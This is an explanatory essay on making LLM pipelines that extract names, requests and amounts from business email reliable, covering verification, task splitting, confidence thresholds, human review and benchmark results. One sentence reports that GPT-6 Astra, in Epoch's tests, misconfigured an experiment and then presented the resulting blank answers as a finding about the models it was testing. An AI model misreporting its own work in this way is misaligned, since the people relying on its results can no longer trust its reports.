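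A text search can't catch a wrong value that appears in the source. "Elon Musk" is in Tom's email, and if Marta Lindqvist's PDF goes missing, £4,200 is still in her email. To catch some of these errors, developers can ask the model to return the passage it used and have code check whether that passage comes from the new text, an old message or the attachment. The search also rejects some correct answers, such as a date the model has converted to a standard format. Repeated attempts can push a model towards any value that passes, so the prompt should allow "not found" as an answer.

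In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested more elaborate checks on invoices. GPT-4o read each invoice twice, first looking for each field by name and then listing whatever values it found. Kumar used AUC to measure how well different signals separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

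| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.69 |
| Agreement between five repeated readings | 0.74 |
| The model's token probabilities | 0.88 |
| Comparison with the scanned text | 0.90 |
| All signals except the second reading | 0.91 |
| All signals | 0.93 |

The first two signals are raw scores, and Kumar trained a classifier on each of the others. The classifier that used only token probabilities did nearly as well as the one that used only the scanned text. Adding the second reading raised AUC only slightly, but it cut the error rate among the answers kept, averaged across cut-offs, by about a third. The test covered only 267 fields and one model. Comparing answers with the scanned text also works only if the scanning software reads the text correctly. If it reads £3,850 as £3,350, the wrong amount will match the scanned text.

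### Split the task, but keep the original in view

Splitting a prompt can help when a model has too many instructions to follow or too much text to read. DocETL searches for a good split in four stages:

1. A model writes a checking prompt for the task and applies it to sample outputs. If they look good enough, the system leaves the step alone.
2. Otherwise, a model rewrites the step using general patterns, such as dividing a long document into chunks or giving each part of the task its own prompt.
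3. The system checks the new steps in the same way and may split them further.
4. It runs the candidate pipelines on sample documents, and a model grades their outputs. The model then compares the six best candidates in pairs, and the system keeps the one with the most wins.

In a test on 50 legal contracts, GPT-4o-mini had to find passages of 41 types. DocETL split the single prompt into 21, each covering one to three related types. The share of relevant passages found rose from 43% to 72%, and the share of extracted passages that were correct rose from 34% to 40%. The cost rose from $0.08 to $1.46. The DocETL paper's headline gains of 21% to 80% are relative improvements over other systems, and the 21% figure is a rise in F1 from 0.39 to 0.48.

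Many splits don't help. When Shankar, Chambers and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 versions of the contract pipeline, only 40% had a higher F1 than the original prompt. A fifth of the versions left the document out of a prompt. The grading model's ranking of the versions agreed only moderately well with their true scores, so developers should test a new split on labelled examples.

Splitting a task into steps can also discard information that a later step needs. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Decomposition Tax* by having open models solve maths problems in several steps. With Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 15.0% when each step saw only the previous step's output, and 55.5% when every step also saw the original problem. A single prompt scored 79.5%, so splitting the task lowered accuracy even when every step saw the problem.

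In a three-step version, Gemma lost 36.5 points when the instructions for one step asked for only the quantities and the question, but 7.0 points when they also asked for the relationships between the quantities. If only one step could see the problem again, showing it to the step after the information was lost worked better than showing it to the step before, for all seven models tested.

The same loss could occur with Helen and Piotr's discounts. If the first step returns "10%, 8%" without including who wrote each figure and when, the next step can't determine which discount is current. The next step should receive the email thread as well as the list. The losses may be smaller for email, since maths problems depend heavily on exact relationships, and the models in this experiment had at most 24 billion parameters.

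Developers can try a different model before splitting any step of the pipeline. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the original pipeline with the best model came within five percentage points of the best rewritten pipeline on three of the six tasks. They also describe a useful split for email, in which "Is this from an executive and about fraud?" becomes two questions. A firm with a staff list can answer the first with code.

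### Add examples of rare cases without harming common ones

If the model still mishandles forwarded emails, developers can put a few in the prompt with the correct answers. They can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on such examples. Fine-tuning takes more work but can work better. At Dream11, the small model trained on Indian names matched them far better than GPT-4o did with examples in its prompt.

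Examples can also teach a model the wrong pattern. A model shown several forwarded emails in which the right name is in the pasted text might start taking names from the quoted history of ordinary replies. Even a small rise in failures on common emails can cancel the gain. In the inbox described earlier, 4% of 5,000 daily emails are forwarded and 8% of those fail. Cutting that rate to 2% prevents 12 failures a day, but raising the failure rate on the 4,750 plain emails from 0.5% to about 0.75% adds about 12.

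*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard against such losses to fine-tuning. The system mixes older examples into the new training data. It keeps the updated model only if accuracy improves significantly on new cases and falls by no more than five points on old ones. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the system reached 70.5% accuracy and beat the standard methods tested. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the safeguard was too strict, and the system scored 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than those methods.

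A five-point allowance would be much too large for the firm, since it would permit about 240 extra failures a day on plain emails. The firm could look for losses with less work by running the old and new versions on a few thousand stored emails and reading only those where the answers differ, because the change has neither helped nor harmed the rest.

### Decide which answers to accept

The pipeline doesn't have to act on every answer. It can give each one a score, accept those above a threshold and send the rest elsewhere. *Coverage* is the share of inputs whose answers it accepts. The error rate among accepted answers is called the *selective risk*. Suppose the pipeline handles 1,000 emails and sends the 100 lowest-scoring answers to a person:

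| | Emails | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Sent to a person | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Accepted | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |

Coverage is 90%, and the error rate among accepted answers is 2.2%. If the pipeline had chosen the 100 emails at random, that rate would have stayed at about 5%.

Any score is limited because it can only select from the correct answers that exist. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that accuracy among accepted answers can't exceed the share of all answers that are right divided by the coverage, which is the share of answers accepted. The pipeline gets 70% of attachment-only emails right. To reach 98% accuracy on the ones it accepts, it can accept at most 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 71%, and a person has to handle the other 29%.

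This limit is useful for checking published results. In Kumar's test, GPT-4o got 73.3% of the fields right, so accuracy at 80% coverage can't exceed 91.6%. Kumar reports a higher figure, which must be a mistake. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes workflows in which people handle only the least trustworthy 1% to 5% of cases. That can work if the pipeline is already very accurate. On Kumar's invoices, reviewing 5% of the fields couldn't raise accuracy on the rest above 77%.

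### Is confidence still informative on unusual inputs?

A confidence threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. The scores don't have to match the true chance of being right. A model that assigns 95% confidence to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones is overconfident, but a threshold of 93% would separate them.

A model's stated confidence often doesn't reflect how hard the input is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to recommend items from catalogues of films, local businesses and toys. The share of recommended items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%, but average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100. The models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, many of which are obscure. Filtering by confidence changed the rate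 of invented items by at most 1.65 percentage points.

The question put to the models was part of the problem. Ravikumar thinks they were rating how good a recommendation was, rather than how likely the item was to be in the catalogue. A pipeline should therefore ask something specific, such as "Did this person write the newest message?" That may improve the score, but the score still needs to be tested.

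A model's stated confidence can help separate right answers from wrong ones even on rare cases. Jiang and colleagues tested models on diagnosing ultra-rare diseases, and eight small open models were right at most 4.6% of the time. Stated confidence was far too high, but how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones varied from little better than chance to an AUC of 0.90. Because so few answers were right, even a perfect ranking could not have made the most confident tenth of answers more than 46% accurate.

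Setting aside the least confident answers helps less when all the answers are very confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that two small models gave with at least 95% confidence and found that only about 74% were right. Setting aside the least confident fifth of these answers raised accuracy by 3.1 points for one model and 5.5 for the other. Confidence is also unreliable when the input contains a false premise, according to *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), which recommends an active check such as looking up the facts. For example, if a customer writes "as you agreed, the discount is 15%", the pipeline should check the firm's records.

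A threshold that works on familiar inputs also may not work on unfamiliar ones. Saeed and colleagues set thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%, then tested small models on changed inputs. Thresholds on the probability of the model's top answer missed the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests, depending on the model. Thresholds on a score that combined several signals missed it in 3 to 5.

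Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On trivia questions like those in its training data, it released more answers than a simpler confidence filter (30.9% vs. 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% vs. 23.0%). On a second set of questions, with a scoring rule that penalised mistakes, it scored worse than never answering.

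Most of these models are small, and better ones may rank their answers more reliably. But the firm should still measure the error rate among accepted answers separately for each important group of emails, because a threshold set using plain emails may not work for forwarded ones.

### Send the rest to a stronger model or a person

In a *cascade*, a cheap model handles most inputs and passes uncertain ones to a stronger model. *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (Shankar, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) added easier questions before the main one. For example, to find out whether a court opinion overturns an earlier decision, a cheap model can first check whether the opinion mentions a lower court. Across eight tasks, the method reduced the cost of running the models by an average of 86% compared with using the strong model for everything.

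The target in these tests was 90% agreement with the strong model, not 90% accuracy. If the strong model is right 90% of the time, a cascade that meets this target could be right only 80% of the time. A stronger model also can't recover a page that the parser dropped.

Since the model's confidence is least dependable on unusual inputs, the firm can also route emails by features that code can detect, such as a forwarded block or an unreadable file. It should choose features that its own tests have linked to failures, because unfamiliarity alone is a poor guide. When Saeed and colleagues set thresholds by how closely an input resembled known ones, the results barely changed.

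Human review becomes harder as errors become rarer. Suppose 1% of the pipeline's answers are wrong, and a check flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Out of 5,000 emails a day, the check flags 45 wrong answers and about 248 right ones. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each needs nearly two and a half hours, and only about 15% of the flagged answers are wrong. If other remedies reduce the error rate to 0.1%, the reviewer still sees about 250 right answers a day but only four or five wrong ones.

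Someone who approves hundreds of correct answers in a row may stop reading carefully. The firm can measure this by adding emails with known errors to the queue. If a reviewer catches only 12 of 20, they are perhaps missing 40% of real errors too. Reviewers also need the original attachment, because anyone who sees only Marta's email will probably approve £4,200.

### The email pipeline with these remedies

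The firm could combine the remedies like this:

1. Code reads the headers, fetches missing messages from the thread and lists the attachments. If a file won't open or a page is missing, the email goes to a person.
2. Code labels new, quoted and forwarded text with its writer and date.
3. Code takes the sender's name from the header, and the model supplies it only for forwarded emails and shared mailboxes.
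4. One prompt lists the requests and another assigns the category, if tests show that separate prompts work better. Both receive the full labelled email.
5. Code checks names and amounts against the source. Failed checks go to a stronger model, and payments go to a person.
6. A person also reads a small random sample of accepted answers, because a threshold can't reveal the errors it lets through.

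| Email | Result | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tom mentions Elon Musk | The header gives Tom Okafor | Someone else may be writing from Tom's account |
| Lek writes from a shared mailbox | The model finds "Lek" in the sign-off | There may be no sign-off |
| A colleague forwards Priya's request | The label identifies Priya as the writer | The colleague may have deleted the lines that name her |
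| Tom replies to the old discount | The pipeline fetches Piotr's correction and records 8% | Tom may still expect 10% |
| Marta sends a scanned invoice | A person sees all three pages and approves £3,850 | The reviewer may miss a misread digit in the account number |
| Tom's reply quotes Helen's month-old request | The label shows that Helen wrote it in May | The model may still mark the email as urgent |

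The last failure is the hardest to prevent with code because the model can misapply a clear rule even when the input is complete and the labels are correct. Senders also make errors. If Marta mistypes the amount in her email and attaches nothing, the wrong amount will pass the check against that email, and a reviewer can catch it only by looking up the order.

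## Do stronger models close the gaps?

Switching to a newer model takes far less work than labelling quoted text or running a review queue. It might also fix the one error the firm's code can't prevent, where the model marks Tom Okafor's email as urgent although the labels show that Helen Marsh wrote the request a month ago. Many of the failures described so far came from models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so a developer could reasonably hope the next upgrade will fix them.

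### Right once or right every time

How dependable a model looks depends heavily on which of two similarly named measures is used. *pass@k* is the chance that it gets a task right at least once in *k* tries, and *pass^k* (read as "pass hat k") is the chance that it gets the task right all *k* times. Researchers already used pass@k for code generation, where software can test several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for customer service, because a customer who gets the wrong refund isn't helped if another run would have got it right.

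If a model gets a task right in *c* of *n* runs, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose the pipeline returns the right answer, "Tom Okafor", in five of six runs and "Elon Musk" in the other. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is one third. pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include at least three right answers.

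In τ-bench, models handled airline and shop requests from a simulated customer. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on one try, but its pass^8, the rate of completing a task on all eight of eight tries, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, pass^8 would have been only 2% (0.61⁸). The model must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

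The email pipeline normally reads each email once, so the expected number of failures a day depends only on single-try accuracy. The pass^k metric helps show whether errors occur at random or recur on particular inputs, such as Ms Osornio's emails.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to questions that most people find easy. The test, from Google, has 544 prompts, some with images, in 20 categories. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each made of a seed question and three close variants. The strict score credits a model with a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, four for each prompt (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

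The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try but averaged only 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of prompts on one try and 92.4% of families on the strict score. On that score, Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% and the weakest model got 18.6%. With 136 families, a gap of a few points between two models could be chance, but the gaps between these three are much larger.

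The fall from about 97% to 86% is smaller than independent errors would produce. A model that was right 96% of the time, independently on every try, would get all 16 answers right only 52% of the time (0.96¹⁶), and one that was right 98% of the time would do so 72% of the time. The leading models did much better than that, so their wrong answers must be concentrated in a few families.

Astra's wrong answers were concentrated in a small share of families. It got 2.2% of answers wrong, or about 0.35 per family of 16 answers, but only 7.6% of families contained any wrong answers. Those families therefore averaged between four and five wrong answers each. One variant may have failed nearly every time, as the fraction 2/7 often did in the arithmetic tests described earlier, or all four variants may have failed about a quarter of the time. The overall scores fit either pattern, but a developer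 would need to know which it was, because voting over several runs would help with the second pattern but not the first.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Faisal, misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

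A harder visual test supports the same conclusion. Humanity's Sixth Sense, from the research arm of Scale and the startup Elorian, asks questions about 522 photographs and video clips, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a score of 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, and 93.1% for people. Failures of perception caused 94% of the errors, and more reasoning didn't help. This makes sense, because a model reasons from what it has picked up from the picture. If it misses that "ninety (90)" is crossed out in a scanned contract, thinking for longer won't correct the mistake.

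These figures suggest that upgrading the model will help less with scans and photographs than with typed emails. They are a poor guide to how often a current model would misread Marta Lindqvist's PDF, because reading a printed invoice is a different task from judging a gap between cars.

### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Models would fail less often on easy questions in general than they do on Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries when tested in May or June 2026. The failure also had to look absurd for such a capable model.

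The same filter can make later progress look larger than it is. Suppose the five models each gave a wrong answer 2% of the time, at random, on every question. About 33% of questions would get at least one wrong answer in twenty tries (1 − 0.98²⁰) and pass the filter. The models would have scored about 94% on those questions during selection, and would score 98% on a second run without having improved.

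Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" on the test over six months, without giving figures. Much of that progress is probably real, given how far models have advanced on other work, but the filter may account for part of it. Google also invites the public to submit questions that current models still get wrong. If it adds those to the test, scores could fall even as models improve, so only results on a fixed set of questions can show a trend.

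Human raters also make mistakes. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, although at least three of four answered each seed question correctly. The best models therefore beat a typical rater on one try. That comparison matters more than the strict score to a firm deciding whether to replace a clerk with a model, though the two will probably make different mistakes.

### Is reliability improving?

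Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that accuracy improved substantially across 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, but reliability improved less. They ran 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times each. They also tested the models with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to these changes, and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

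Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency, one part of that score, as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which a model completes a task. A model that always fails a task scores 1 on it, the same as one that always succeeds. If a newer model completes that task in four runs out of five, it scores only 0.36, even though most users would prefer it. The researchers chose measures like this to separate reliability from accuracy, so a flat score doesn't mean that failures are as common as they were in 2024.

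The study's more specific results are mixed. Recent models broke the rules of a task much less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. But on GAIA, their confidence was not noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and in some of the newest models it was worse. Rewording an instruction still affected some models much more than others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. The study covers only two benchmarks, and the newest models in it, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best.

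IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test on real spreadsheets and reports, the kind of files people attach to emails. One question asks for California's Medicaid spending on medical transport. OpenAI says Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. These questions are harder than finding the total on an invoice, but a leading model still got more than a third of them wrong at least once.

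Progress on longer pieces of work is fast but incomplete. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of real freelance projects AI completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's tasks and graded the results as it would an employee's work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

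In the next round, three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models. None of them met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. If the two rounds are comparable, only one of the two companies gained from its upgrade, and that gain was large.

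The models Epoch tested did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on open-ended ones, which is encouraging for a pipeline that extracts names and requests. But one of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

Fable 5.2 still makes simple errors. It failed at least one of 16 easy questions in about a quarter of the families in Humanity's First Exam. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and so are harder to describe. That may well be how it feels to use the model.

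### Do failures move when the model changes?

A new model can have a higher average score and still fail on emails that the old one handled correctly. Suppose the firm's upgrade cuts failures from 55 a day to 30. The old model might have failed on all 30 of those emails too, or 20 of them could be new failures, and the pipeline would then be worse for some customers.

One cause is that developers write prompts around the habits of a particular model. To stop the "Dear Elon" error, they might have added "The sender is never someone mentioned in the body of the email." The old model followed this loosely and still found Priya Nair's name in a forwarded request. A newer, stronger model that follows instructions more strictly would return "unknown", exposing a mistake that was already in the prompt.

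Some default behaviours also get worse. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was in the past. This is one writer's judgement, though he also reports mostly negative feedback from users. If he is right, a prompt that relied on the earlier model's common sense would need more detail after the upgrade.

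Fronset, a company that recommends the cheapest adequate model for each step of a pipeline, has also compared two versions of Claude Sonnet. Its *A Newer Model Version Can Be Less Reliable on the First Attempt* reports that Sonnet 5.5 gave a usable first answer in 97.8% of 5,793 attempts, compared with 98.5% of 22,204 for the older Sonnet 4.6. At 5,000 emails a day, that would mean 110 unusable first answers from the newer model and 75 from the older one. The samples are large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two models may have received different kinds of work, and a usable answer may still be wrong.

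Moving to a larger model also has uneven effects. In Fronset's *Moving Up a Model Family Is Not a Reliable Upgrade*, the smallest of three Claude 5.5 models scored highest at extracting document structure, with 8.35 compared with 7.85 for Opus and 7.6 for Sonnet, but Opus clearly beat it at writing titles. Fronset gives no margins of error for the extraction scores and benefits if firms choose a model for each step separately. The results are therefore better evidence for testing an upgrade than for choosing the smallest model.

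On their own, the firm's regression tests are a poor way to judge an upgrade. They consist of emails that the old model got wrong, so they have the same bias as the questions in Humanity's First Exam. The new model will probably do better on them even if it is no better overall, and they contain none of the emails that only the new model gets wrong. Developers can find those emails by comparing the two models on stored mail, as they would after fine-tuning.

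### Do inputs get stranger as models improve?

A better model may encourage a firm to give it harder work. Suppose an upgrade halves the failure rate on each of the three kinds of email used earlier to calculate the overall rate. The firm therefore tells suppliers they can now send invoices with no covering message, and attachment-only emails grow from 1% to 10% of the traffic, replacing plain ones.

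| | Attachment-only share | Overall failure rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 1.1% | 55 |
| New model, same emails | 1% | 0.5% | 27 |
| New model, more attachments | 10% | 1.9% | 94 |

The new model is twice as reliable on every kind of email, but the pipeline fails more often than before. The pipeline's failure rate would match the old one if attachment-only emails made up slightly less than 5% of the traffic.

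Firms may also stop checking the work of stronger models. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable when it acts alone. Epoch partly automated its basic charts once a model could usually produce an acceptable one. That was sensible because charts are easy to check, but paying invoices requires a higher standard.

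There is little direct evidence on whether inputs are getting stranger as fast as models improve. To measure this, a firm would have to keep a sample of its mail from each year and run the same model on every sample. If the model failed more often on later samples, the mail would be getting harder for it.

### Why better models don't tell developers what they receive

A better model doesn't close the comprehension gap by itself. In one respect it makes the gap harder to close, because developers learn about unusual inputs largely from failures. When a weak model mishandles the first email with a photograph of a broken chair, a developer looks into it and learns that customers have started sending photographs. A strong model may file the first hundred such emails correctly, so nobody finds out until a photograph shows something the model can't handle.

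Failures also take longer to find as they become rarer. If 1% of traces are failures, someone who reads random traces at 30 seconds each will find one about every 50 minutes. At 0.1%, it takes more than eight hours. A firm that reads the same number of traces after an upgrade will learn less about the remaining failures, and may conclude that there are none.

Stronger models can help if developers use them to sort and summarise inputs, as Clio does, and are probably better at this than the small models of 2024. But a model that mistakes "Osornio" for a misspelling won't report it as an unusual name.

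Some inputs that developers don't foresee require a decision about how to handle them. Until somebody notices that people write from shared mailboxes, nobody at the firm will decide which name to record for Lek, and a stronger model can only make a more sensible guess.
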